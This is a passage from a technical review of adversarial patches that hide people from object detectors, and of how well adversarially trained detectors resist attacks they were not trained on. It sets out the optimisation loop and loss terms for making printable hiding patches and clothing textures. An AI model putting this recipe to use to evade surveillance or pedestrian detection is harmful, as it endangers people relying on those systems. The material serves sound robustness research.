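# How well adversarially trained object detectors resist attacks they were not trained on

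## How object detectors are attacked with printed patterns and trained to resist them

An object detector is a model, nowadays a neural network, that draws a rectangular box around each object in an image and gives the box a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Surveillance systems use detectors to notice intruders, and self-driving cars use them to locate pedestrians and other vehicles.

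Since about 2018, researchers have shown that a printed pattern can make a detector miss the object that carries it. An attack that makes a detector miss an object is called a hiding attack, and a pattern of this kind that covers one region of the image or object is called an adversarial patch. The usual defense is to train the detector on images that contain such patterns. It is hard to say how much this helps against other patterns, partly because "adversarial training" refers to two quite different procedures.

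### From an image to scored boxes

Most detectors follow one of two designs. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a one-stage detector in which a single network goes from pixels to boxes in one pass. YOLO resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 × 7 grid. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. For each cell, the network outputs two boxes, each with a position, width, height and confidence, and one set of class probabilities that the two boxes share. Training pushes the confidence towards zero if the cell contains no object, and otherwise towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true one.

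The system then multiplies each box's confidence by the class probabilities, which gives 98 boxes with a score for every class. It discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest. YOLO has gone through many versions since, but a review, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), still describes the design as one forward pass followed by non-maximum suppression.

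Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) works in two stages. First, a stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that describe what each area of the image contains. A small network slides over this map. At every position, it adjusts the coordinates of nine reference boxes (three sizes in three shapes) and gives each an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, which produce more than 20,000 candidate boxes. Only the best few hundred go on to the second stage, where another network assigns each region a class and corrects its box.

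An attacker can hide a person from YOLO by pushing the scores of the boxes around that person below the threshold. With Faster R-CNN, the attacker can either stop the first stage from proposing the region or make the second stage label it as background. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, tried a patch that Google researchers had designed against image classifiers (models that give a whole picture a single label) and found that Faster R-CNN still detected everything in the scene. They attributed this to the number of candidate regions, which is far more than a patch aimed at a single label can affect. Attacks on detectors therefore needed a different method.

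### How an attacker makes a hiding patch

The standard example is the patch in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which later papers call AdvPatch. It is a square of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, but the same AdvPatch has to work on people who differ in clothing, build and pose. The patch targets YOLOv2, which outputs five boxes per grid cell, each with its own objectness score.

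The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the detector over photographs of pedestrians and keep the boxes that it draws around people.
2. Take the current patch (random pixels at the start), rotate it by up to 20 degrees either way, change its size, brightness and contrast at random, and add some noise.
3. Paste the result onto each person, at a fixed place relative to the box.
4. Feed the images to the detector and read off the highest objectness score that remains.
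5. Compute how a small change in each pixel of the patch would change that score, and move the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
6. Go back to step 2 with the next batch of images.

Step 5 uses gradient descent, the same method used to train neural networks, but it changes the patch's pixels while the detector's weights stay fixed. Every operation between the patch and the score, including the rotation and pasting, must allow gradients to pass through it. The random changes in step 2 simulate the conditions in which a camera captures a printed patch. Without them, the loop could produce a pattern that works only at one exact angle and brightness.

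In symbols, with the averaging over images and transformations written out, the attacker looks for the patch

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{obj}(A(P,x,t))\big]+\alpha\,L_{nps}(P)+\beta\,L_{tv}(P)$$

Here $A(P,x,t)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $P$ pasted in under the random transformation $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is the average over photographs and transformations. The first term, $L_{obj}$, is the highest objectness score in the image, so lowering it hides people. The second is a non-printability score,

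$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|,$$

which adds up the distance from each pixel $p$ to the nearest colour $c$ in the set $C$ that a printer can produce. The third is the total variation,

$$L_{tv}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{v(p)^2+h(p)^2},$$

where $v(p)$ and $h(p)$ are the differences in value between the pixel $p$ and its neighbours below and to the right. This term is large when neighbouring pixels differ. It favours smooth patches over noisy ones. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much printability and smoothness count against hiding power, and Thys and colleagues chose them by trial.

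They compared three versions of the first term, which lowered the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. They tested the patches on the Inria test set of pedestrian photographs, with the detector's threshold set at 0.4. Of the people YOLOv2 detected without a patch, they counted how many it still detected with one. A patch of random noise left 87.14% detected, so simply covering part of a person lowers detection by about 13 points. Patches that lowered the class score left 77.58% detected, compared with 39.31% for the product and 26.46% for objectness alone. Lowering the class score worked less well because the optimiser tended to swap "person" for another class. One patch whose loss included the class score came to look like a teddy bear, which is a class in YOLOv2's training data.

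The best patch hid nearly three in four people. In most of its failures, the patch was off the centre of the body, where the training loop had never placed it. The evidence for the printed version is weaker. It works "quite well" in film of people holding it, but there is no success rate.

### Average precision, with a small example

The share of people a detector finds depends on the threshold chosen, so most later work reports average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, sets out the calculation. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps a true box sufficiently. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5, which two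 boxes of the same size just meet if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. Suppose the test photographs contain four people and the detector outputs five boxes. Sort the boxes by confidence and go down the list:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
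|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP multiplies each increase in recall by the highest precision available at that recall or above, then adds the results: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The fourth person adds nothing because no box covers them.

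If the person in the second box holds up a patch and the box vanishes, the sum becomes 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67, and AP drops to 42. If the patch instead lowers the box's confidence to 0.30, the correct detection moves to the bottom of the list and AP drops only to 57. A camera system with a threshold of 0.4 would miss the person in either case, so AP can make a hiding attack look milder than it is in practice.

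Average precision (AP) also depends on how the precision-recall curve is smoothed. Padilla and colleagues scored the same list of detections with two accepted smoothing methods and got 26.84 and 24.56. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, and comparisons within one table of results are safest. When a test covers many classes, papers usually report the mean of the classes' AP values (mAP).

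### Two procedures under one name

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(f_\theta(x),y)$ measures how far the model's output on an image $x$ lies from the right answer $y$. Nothing in that average guards against images that someone has altered on purpose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed to replace it with

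$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

In min-max adversarial training, the set $S$ contains every perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to the image that does the most harm given the current weights. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Because this changes the weights, the next training step computes a new attack.

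Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by taking several gradient steps that increase the loss and projecting the perturbation back into $S$ after each one. This is slow because each step normally requires another forward and backward pass through the network. The resulting model's robustness is limited by how closely the search approximates the maximum.

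Most work of this kind has used image classifiers and ℓ∞ perturbations, changes to the whole image in which no pixel value moves by more than a small fixed amount, for example 4 steps on a scale of 255. For detectors and patches, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta}L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p\odot M),y\big)\Big]$$

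The mask $M$ is one inside the patch and zero elsewhere, so multiplying by it pixel by pixel ($\odot$) removes the perturbation outside the patch. Inside the patch, the bound $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in the attacker's objective) can be as large as the full range of brightness. The detector's loss, $L_d$, measures errors in both boxes and classes.

Fixed-patch retraining is much simpler. Someone makes a handful of patches $P_1,\dots,P_K$ against an existing detector, pastes them into training images, adds these images to the original ones and trains again. The loss is, roughly,

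$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(f_\theta(A(P_k,x)),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ reflects the share of patched images and $A(P_k,x)$ is again the image with the patch pasted in. There is no maximum in this formula. The patches are constants, made for weights that the detector no longer has, and they stay as they are while it learns. The procedure is cheap, because someone has to optimise each patch only once.

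A low final training loss means different things for the two procedures. Min-max training runs a new search against the model at every step, so a low loss means that the search could no longer find a perturbation in $S$ that did much damage. After fixed-patch retraining, it means only that the $K$ patches used in training have stopped working. The detector may have learned to find people from whatever part of the body remains visible, or it may have learned what those $K$ patches look like, and the loss is low in both cases. An attacker who runs the patch-making loop again on the new weights may well find a new patch that works as well as the old ones did before retraining.

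The literature uses "adversarial training" for both min-max training and retraining on fixed patches. Li and colleagues use the term for the min-max procedure, while Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, use it for retraining YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on fixed patches. *DOEPatch* also uses "Min-Max adversarial training" for how it generates the patches. That procedure minimizes a combined score from several target detectors over the patch's pixels and maximizes it over the weight given to each detector, but it does not make any detector more robust. A failure of fixed-patch retraining is therefore weak evidence against min-max training, and a success of min-max training gives little support to retraining on fixed patches.

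### What the attacker knows and what the defender has seen

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* treats a precise definition of the attacks to resist as the first step towards any guarantee, and the set $S$ in the min-max formula is that definition. Training of this kind aims for robustness to attacks in $S$, and may or may not also make the model robust to attacks outside it.

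In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, as Thys and colleagues did with YOLOv2. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Attackers commonly get around this through transfer, which means making the patch on a detector they do have and hoping it also works on the target.

Early papers disagree on how well patches transfer between detectors. Liu and colleagues optimised a patch on YOLO and reported that it cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 1.72. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Later measurements by Tan and colleagues on the Inria images support Thys and colleagues' finding. AdvPatch lowered the AP of YOLOv2, for which it was made, from 80.68 to 12.59, but lowered that of YOLOv3 only from 87.00 to 70.08 and that of a Faster R-CNN from 90.53 to 74.17.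 Part of the explanation may be that the patches of Liu and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to become the only object the detector reported. They were also easier to make effective because they were placed in the image as raw pixels and did not have to work after being printed.

Patches do more damage when the attacker has white-box access to the detector. Li and colleagues ran the AdvPatch recipe directly against an undefended Faster R-CNN and lowered its AP50 on Inria from 96.2 to 37.3, a loss of 59 points. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the patch borrowed from YOLOv2 caused a loss of 16. The two papers use different models and scoring, but those differences can hardly explain a gap that large. The recipe was first aimed at YOLOv2, which is long obsolete, but Li and colleagues found that it also lowered the AP50 of an undefended DN-DETR, a much newer transformer-based detector,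 to 2.4.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and optimises the patch against the defended detector. If a detector's only defence is its training, this means running the optimisation loop on the new weights. Replaying an old patch against a retrained detector is a far weaker test, because the patch was not optimised against the new weights. Li and colleagues evaluated every defence in their comparison with white-box adaptive attacks, whereas Tan and colleagues tested their retrained detectors with ready-made patches, so a high AP does not show the same degree of robustness in both papers.

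An attack is seen if the defence was trained or tuned on attacks from the same family, and unseen otherwise. A family is a group of attacks that share a way of making the pattern and a set of limits on it, though the boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. Whether an attack is seen is separate from whether it is adaptive. A new AdvPatch optimised against a detector that trained on AdvPatches is adaptive but seen, even though its pixels are new. An adversarial texture, which is an optimised pattern that covers a whole outfit, is unseen for a detector that trained only on patches, even if the attacker made the texture years ago for another model. An attack that is both adaptive and unseen is the hardest case for the defender.

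The claim examined here, which goes back to the retraining experiment of Tan and colleagues, is that a detector trained on adversarial patches resists those patches but remains vulnerable to other attacks. The degree of vulnerability varies by attack, and the detector's results on its training patches do not predict it.

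## The retraining experiment behind the claim of instability

The claim comes from a short passage in a paper about attacks. Tan and colleagues set out to make a patch that hides people from several detectors at once. They then retrained two detectors on their own patches to show that the patches are also useful to defenders. They concluded that the retraining helps a great deal, but that the retrained detectors still show "instability when faced with other unknown attacks". The experiment appears in the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in September 2024. The two detectors, Faster R-CNN (2015) and YOLOv3 (2018), were already old by then. Their scores therefore don't show how a current detector would do, but later work on newer detectors has found parts of the same pattern.

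### One patch against several detectors

The obvious remedy for poor transfer between detectors is to optimise the patch to lower the sum of the scores that several detectors give to the people in patched images. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each detector. When Tan and colleagues weighted YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN equally, they got a patch that cut the AP of Faster R-CNN to 50.29 but left YOLOv3 at 82.66. With weights of 0.05 and 0.95, YOLOv3 fell to 40.25 but Faster R-CNN stayed at 76.45.

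Their own patch, DOEPatch (for "dynamically optimized ensemble"), avoids the manual choice by adjusting the weights during the optimisation. For $K$ detectors, the problem is

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{w\in W}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,L_i(p)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\lVert w-\frac{1}{K}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $L_i(p)$ grows with the confidence of every "person" box that detector $i$ still outputs when people carry the patch $p$, and $W$ contains all sets of non-negative weights that add up to one. In each round, the optimiser first holds the weights fixed and changes the patch's pixels to lower the weighted sum. It then holds the patch fixed and moves weight towards the detectors that still find the most people, so the next patch update concentrates on them. The last term pulls the weights towards equality. With $\gamma=0$ the patch would target whichever detector resists most, and with a very large $\gamma$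 the method becomes a plain average. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and got a patch that brought YOLOv3 down to 45.09 and Faster R-CNN to 47.10.

The letters after a patch's name stand for the detectors it was optimised against. DOEPatch(YY) targets YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, DOEPatch(YF) targets YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and DOEPatch(YYF) targets all three. For comparison, Tan and colleagues used the same kind of loss to make three patches against single detectors. They named these EmPatch, with the label Y1 for YOLOv2, Y2 for YOLOv3 and F for Faster R-CNN.

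### Training on one patch and testing on ten

Tan and colleagues randomly selected 120 images for training, 30 for validation and 180 for testing from the Inria Person dataset. They pasted one of the three DOEPatches into the 120 training images, added these to the detector's original training data and retrained the detector for 100 passes through the data. They saved a copy of the model every ten passes and kept the one that did best on the validation images, which also carried patches. They did this for each of the three patches with each of two detectors, producing six retrained models.

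They then tested all six, along with the two original detectors, on clean images and on images with each of ten patches. Six patches were their own, and four came from earlier work. AdvPatch is the patch of Thys and colleagues, TCEGA comes from research on adversarial textures for clothing, NaPatch is a naturalistic patch made with an image generator, and UpcPatch is also meant to be inconspicuous. UpcPatch targets Faster R-CNN, and the other three target YOLOv2.

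The table gives the AP for the class "person". Bold marks the patch that the detector had trained on.

| Test images | YOLOv3, original | trained on YY | trained on YF | trained on YYF | Faster R-CNN, original | trained on YY | trained on YF | trained on YYF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.25 | 92.18 | 93.18 | 90.41 | 92.77 | 92.85 | 93.32 | 93.36 |
| DOEPatch(YY) | 26.17 | **87.84** | 59.47 | 63.35 | 64.82 | **87.50** | 75.14 | 80.77 |
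| DOEPatch(YF) | 42.25 | 66.51 | **90.26** | 88.92 | 47.17 | 60.61 | **81.10** | 78.85 |
| DOEPatch(YYF) | 47.86 | 76.82 | 88.07 | **89.01** | 48.49 | 66.55 | 82.58 | **82.02** |
| EmPatch(Y1) | 61.45 | 89.98 | 75.13 | 77.46 | 64.38 | 87.77 | 72.74 | 79.67 |
| EmPatch(Y2) | 30.87 | 62.75 | 83.24 | 81.24 | 90.37 | 90.30 | 93.66 | 90.77 |
| EmPatch(F) | 83.77 | 81.98 | 86.91 | 87.91 | 48.92 | 58.47 | 80.82 | 77.96 |
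| AdvPatch | 71.21 | 87.71 | 88.68 | 88.25 | 70.30 | 85.34 | 82.02 | 83.26 |
| TCEGA | 55.63 | 66.25 | 88.37 | 89.34 | 74.65 | 83.65 | 90.36 | 89.11 |
| NaPatch | 76.89 | 76.14 | 78.48 | 78.97 | 88.75 | 90.54 | 90.46 | 90.63 |
| UpcPatch | 86.22 | 82.91 | 76.48 | 78.09 | 90.35 | 89.14 | 91.08 | 92.75 |

The method works against the patch used in training. After training on DOEPatch(YY), YOLOv3's score on that patch rose from 26.17 to 87.84, about four points below its clean score. The same model scored only 62.75 on EmPatch(Y2), which Tan and colleagues had made against YOLOv3 alone. That is twice the original detector's score but still 29 points below the clean score. The model trained on DOEPatch(YF) was instead weaker against DOEPatch(YY), scoring 59.47 on it and 83.24 on EmPatch(Y2).

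Several patches lost most of their effect on retrained models that had not been trained on them. Retraining YOLOv3 on DOEPatch(YF) raised its score on TCEGA from 55.63 to 88.37. The model trained on DOEPatch(YY) reached 89.98 on EmPatch(Y1), slightly more than on its own training patch. All three retrained YOLOv3 models gained about 17 points on AdvPatch, so a defender who tested only on that patch would have concluded that the choice of training patch makes no difference.

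By contrast, retraining made YOLOv3 more vulnerable to UpcPatch. Its score on the patch fell from 86.22 to 76.48 after training on DOEPatch(YF), while its score on clean images rose. UpcPatch had originally lowered YOLOv3's score by three points relative to clean images, but after the retraining it lowered it by nearly 17. The defence therefore made a patch that had barely worked moderately useful to an attacker. The other two retrained YOLOv3 models also scored lower on UpcPatch than the original model did. Retraining barely changed the results on NaPatch.

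Faster R-CNN's results were also uneven, but less so. Training on DOEPatch(YF) raised its score on EmPatch(F) from 48.92 to 80.82, while training on DOEPatch(YY) raised it only to 58.47. No score fell by more than 1.21 points, so only the YOLOv3 results are evidence that retraining can do real harm. Faster R-CNN also recovered less fully than YOLOv3 on the patches it had trained on, and in two of three cases its score stayed more than 11 points below its clean score.

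### What "instability" means here

In machine learning, instability usually means that the loss fluctuates or diverges during training. Tan and colleagues use the word in that sense when they discuss how the detector weights can destabilise the optimisation of a patch, but not in their sentence about retrained detectors. Nothing suggests that the retraining failed to converge, and all six retrained models did at least as well on clean images as the originals.

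"Instability" here refers to uneven results across attacks. For one retrained YOLOv3, tested on one set of photographs, the change in AP ranged from a gain of 61.67 to a loss of 3.31, depending on the patch. The term does not refer to variation between repeated training runs, because Tan and colleagues report only one run per model. They do not define or quantify instability, and an average over the ten patches would hide the differences between them.

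### Similarity as an explanation

Tan and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between patches, with a retrained detector resisting test patches whose features resemble those it trained on. They give two reasons for the UpcPatch result. The original YOLOv3 already scored high on UpcPatch, which left little room to improve. UpcPatch also differs a lot from the training patches, so retraining biased the model towards the features of those patches at the expense of others.

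Lack of room to improve can explain the absence of a gain, but not a loss of almost ten points. The explanation based on similarity is more plausible, but Tan and colleagues never measured how similar any two patches are, so the only evidence that UpcPatch differs in the relevant way is the poor score that the difference is meant to explain.

The list of target detectors offers a rough independent check. If patches made against the same detectors share features, a model should do best against patches whose targets overlap with those of its training patch. Some results fit this pattern. Faster R-CNN resisted EmPatch(F) far better after training on DOEPatch(YF), which also targets Faster R-CNN, than after training on DOEPatch(YY), which does not. Other results do not fit. TCEGA and DOEPatch(YY) both target YOLOv2, yet YOLOv3 gained only 10.62 points on TCEGA from training on DOEPatch(YY) and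 32.74 from DOEPatch(YF), which does not target YOLOv2. Tan and colleagues optimised DOEPatch(YYF) against both of the detectors that DOEPatch(YY) targets, but YOLOv3 trained on DOEPatch(YYF) reached only 63.35 on DOEPatch(YY). Some other kind of similarity may well govern the results, but a defender who knew only each patch's target detectors could not have predicted which patches would remain dangerous.

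### How far the scores can be trusted

Two of the gains reported in the paper are inconsistent with its other figures, though neither error changes the pattern. The text gives YOLOv3's gain on DOEPatch(YY) as 64.67, but the table gives 61.67, which matches the difference between the scores. For the same model on DOEPatch(YF), the table lists a gain of 21.26, but the scores beside it, 42.25 and 66.51, differ by 24.26, so either the gain or one of the scores is a misprint.

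Sampling error is a bigger worry, since 180 photographs is a small test set. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, count 904 labelled people in the 288 Inria test images, which would put roughly 565 in a sample of 180. Tan and colleagues provide a more direct gauge, because they also tested the original YOLOv3 with the same patches on all 288 images. Those scores differ from the ones in the retraining table by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Some of this noise cancels when the same photographs are used before and after retraining. Even so, the loss of 0.75 on NaPatch, the loss of 1.79 on EmPatch(F) and most of the small changes for Faster R-CNN could be noise. The loss of 9.74 on UpcPatch and the gaps of 25 to 30 points between one DOEPatch and another are well outside the range of 1.1 to 3.5 points.

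Without repeated runs, we can't directly measure how much chance in training affects a score. The YOLOv3 models trained on DOEPatch(YF) and DOEPatch(YYF) allow a rough estimate. Their scores differ by at most four points in every row of the table, so chance probably has a modest effect. The close scores also suggest that the two patches are nearly interchangeable as training material for YOLOv3, which would leave about two distinct training conditions for that detector instead of the three in the design.

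The ten test patches are not independent of one another either. Six come from one laboratory and use one kind of loss, with overlapping target detectors, and AdvPatch was made by a similar method. Only TCEGA, NaPatch and UpcPatch are reasonably separate tests. The retrained YOLOv3 models gained between 11 and 34 points on TCEGA, gained almost nothing on NaPatch, and lost between 3 and 10 points on UpcPatch. These results refute the idea that retraining on one patch brings a uniform benefit, but three patches are far too few to estimate how a retrained detector would fare against unknown attacks in general.

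For both detectors, every retrained model scored lowest against one of the six patches that Tan and colleagues had made themselves. An attacker could therefore have exposed the weakness with another of those patches, without an unusual method.

### The missing control

Retraining on 120 Inria photographs with patches raised YOLOv3's clean score by 1.2 to 3.9 points, which Tan and colleagues count as a further benefit of adversarial training. They did not retrain a detector on the same photographs without patches, so the increase could just as well come from the extra photographs, which resemble the test set. If so, the photographs also account for a few points of every other gain.

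Bayer and colleagues ran the missing comparison in their 2024 study. They trained a small detector, YOLOv7-tiny, from scratch on 585 Inria images and tested it with 375 patches, all made against a single pretrained YOLOv7-tiny under five settings. Trained without patches, the detector had an AP50 of 80 on clean images and 71 under attack. When they placed one fixed patch on about a quarter of the people in the training images, AP50 rose to 85 on clean images and 89 under attack. Since both models saw the same photographs, the 18-point gain under attack must come from the patch. Most of the large gains in Tan and colleagues' table are therefore probably real too. Training on one patch also made hundreds of others less effective, which shows how far resistance can spread among closely related patches.

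Bayer and colleagues attribute the gain on clean images to the small size of the dataset, because patches act as a kind of data augmentation (artificial variety in the training images) when photographs are scarce. When they repeated the test with CrowdHuman, which has 15,000 training images, training with the patch lowered the clean score from 95 to 89 and raised the score under attack from 84 to 93. A defender with plenty of data should therefore not expect the improvement on clean images that Tan and colleagues report.

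The CrowdHuman models also provide a parallel to UpcPatch. Bayer and colleagues pasted plain, non-adversarial grey squares onto people. The detector trained without patches scored 85 on these images, while the detector trained on one adversarial patch scored 76, so retraining had made the model worse at handling a simple obstruction. When they cut the share of patched people in training from 25% to 5%, the difference disappeared (82 without the patch and 83 with it). This kind of damage seems to depend on how heavily the training data is patched.

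### When the attacker answers the retraining

The experiment's most serious limit is that Tan and colleagues used no adaptive attacks. A low score such as 59.47 is still solid evidence of a remaining weakness, because an attacker with access to the model could do at least as well as the old patches. But a high score such as 87.84 is evidence only that one particular patch no longer works.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), describes an informal trial that alternated between retraining a person detector and making new patches, through four successive models. It reports that the patches from every round performed well as attacks. Patches varied greatly between models but looked much alike when made against the same one. Retraining changed what effective patches looked like but did not prevent them.

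Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested this systematically on YOLOv10, a much more recent detector. They made a patch, retrained the detector on it, and made a new patch against the retrained detector, repeating the process until they had five retrained models. Each round still used fixed-patch retraining. They ran four versions of the experiment, making either one or three new patches per round and training on either the latest patches only or all patches so far. For testing, they made four more patches per round in the same way and kept them out of training.

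They compared the patches with grey squares of the same size to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of a person. Grey squares alone lowered the AP from 59 to 52. (These figures are lower than AP50 would be because they average over stricter overlap requirements.) In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no old ones, adversarial patches lowered it by a further 10 points on average and up to 16. Every retrained model did better than the original detector against the first round of patches. But patches made against retrained models did more damage, on average, than those from the first round.

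When each round used three new patches and no old ones, each retrained model from the second onwards did worse than its predecessor on the patches the predecessor had trained on. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data prevented this forgetting. Later models tended to be more robust than earlier ones, but the detector did not recover fully in any version of the experiment, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not sufficient. They ask for caution because they tested only the class "person" and used different patch sizes for making patches and for retraining. Optimising a single patch also took about three and a half hours, so they could not run enough rounds to find out whether the cycle of attack and retraining eventually stabilises.

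These results make the conclusion of Tan and colleagues look too mild. Their retrained YOLOv3 had uneven results against patches that nobody had adapted to it, and an attacker who adapts the patch should do better. Their experiment cannot show whether a wider range of training patches would even out the results, because each model trained on only one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) gives some reason to think it might. It found that defences trained on a narrow range of patches may overfit and do poorly on other kinds, but that retraining them on a much more varied collection improved their results even on patches not in that collection.

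## The ways in which an attack can be new to a detector

Suppose a detector was trained on photographs of people carrying square adversarial patches. The next attack may have different pixels, come from a different model, cover a whole outfit or target a thermal camera. Papers call all of these attacks "unseen", though some differ from the training patches much more than others. This section orders them by how much of the attack changes, from least to most. Measurements on trained detectors support only parts of this order.

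### A new pattern or a new source model

The smallest change is to repeat the same optimisation from different random pixels, which produces a new patch that often looks similar. Adversarial training carries over well to such patches. In the Inria experiment of Bayer and colleagues, training on one patch also weakened hundreds of others optimised against the same detector, called the source model.

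An attacker can also keep the method and change the source model. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used one method to make printed clothes against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with min-max training against ℓ∞ perturbations, and one with Feature Norm Clip (FNC), a filter that caps the unusually strong internal signals that patches tend to cause. Two people wore the clothes and turned round in front of a camera. The attack success rate is the share of video frames in which the detector drew no "person" box that had a confidence above 0.5 and overlapped the true box by more than half.

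Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector succeeded against the ℓ∞-trained one in only 5.47% of frames, while clothes designed to fool the ℓ∞-trained detector succeeded against it in 76.56%. Against the undefended detector, the clothes designed for the ℓ∞-trained one succeeded in 67.97% of frames, compared with 96.09% for the clothes designed for the undefended detector.

An attack made on a new source model can therefore be nearly harmless or very effective, depending on how the source relates to the target. The danger to a retrained detector comes from patches made on that detector, even with the method used for its training patches, as the repeated rounds on YOLOv10 showed. An attacker who doesn't know which version is in use can optimise against several at once. Zhang and colleagues optimised a further set of clothes against all three versions together, and it succeeded in at least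 64.84% of frames against each.

### Size, number and position

Most patch research fixes the size of the patch relative to the person, usually with an edge one fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the edge by a factor of up to 1.5, which multiplies the area by up to 2.25. They kept the patch's resolution at 300 × 300 pixels, so the attacker had no extra values to adjust.

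Faster R-CNN with the FNC filter kept an AP above 53 against every patch tested at the usual size, while the undefended detector's AP fell to 37.30. Enlarging patches made on the undefended detector did little harm to the filtered one, whose AP stayed above 60. But patches made on the filtered detector grew much stronger with size. At 1.5 times the usual edge length, the filtered detector did no better against them than the undefended detector did against an ordinary patch of the same size. The filter failed only when patches were both enlarged and made on the filtered detector. FNC involves no training on patches, so this is only indirect evidence about retrained detectors.

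The number of copies of a pattern also matters. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) tested five existing patterns on simulated people, with and without tiling, which means repeating the pattern until it covers the clothing. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, against an undefended YOLOv5.

| Pattern | Without tiling | Tiled over the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 12.6 | 62.1 |
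| NatPatch (2021), a naturalistic patch | 37.7 | 66.7 |
| AdvTexture (2022), a pattern for clothing | 39.1 | 96.9 |
| T-SEA (2023), a patch designed to transfer | 41.2 | 94.6 |
| AdvReal (2026), a recent patch | 72.5 | 97.2 |

Unoptimised random camouflage reached 12.8%, so a single AdvPatch hid people no better than an ordinary busy print. Tiling the AdvPatch pattern made it about five times as effective.

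Moving a patch to a new position can weaken the attack as well as the defence. AdvPatch mostly failed when it was away from the centre of the body, and Zhang and colleagues found that their textures also lost some of their effect when shifted. Including random shifts in the optimisation reduced this drop. None of these experiments changed the patch's shape, so it is an assumption that a new shape is about as big a change as a new position.

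### Patterns that look natural

A patch usually looks like garish abstract art when the attacker can set every pixel freely. A naturalistic patch has to look like an ordinary picture. Hu, Kung and colleagues made such patches in 2021 by searching the images that an existing image generator can produce.

Such a generator is a network $G$ that has learned from many photographs to turn a list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, into a plausible picture. The attacker leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the list. Without the extra penalties for printing and smoothness, the problem becomes

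$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{obj}(A(G(z),x,t))\big]$$

This is the AdvPatch objective with the generated picture $G(z)$ in place of the free pixels $P$. Gradients flow from the detector's score back through the pasted picture and the generator to $z$. Each update to $z$ changes the whole picture. The result stays close to what the generator learned to produce, so the attack misses most of the patterns that optimising the pixels directly would find.

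The evidence is mixed on whether requiring a patch to look natural makes it worse at hiding objects. As one would expect, the naturalistic NaPatch did less damage than AdvPatch to the original YOLOv3 used by Tan and colleagues, but the naturalistic patch was the stronger of the two in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, retraining undid nearly all of AdvPatch's damage to YOLOv3 but hardly any of NaPatch's. This suggests that a naturalistic patch is further from the training set than a new free-pixel patch is, although the result covers only one naturalistic patch and one detector.

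### Textures over the whole body

A square patch works only while it faces the camera. As the wearer turns, the patch appears narrower and then goes out of view. Adversarial textures avoid this problem by covering the clothes, and the two best-known examples do so in different ways.

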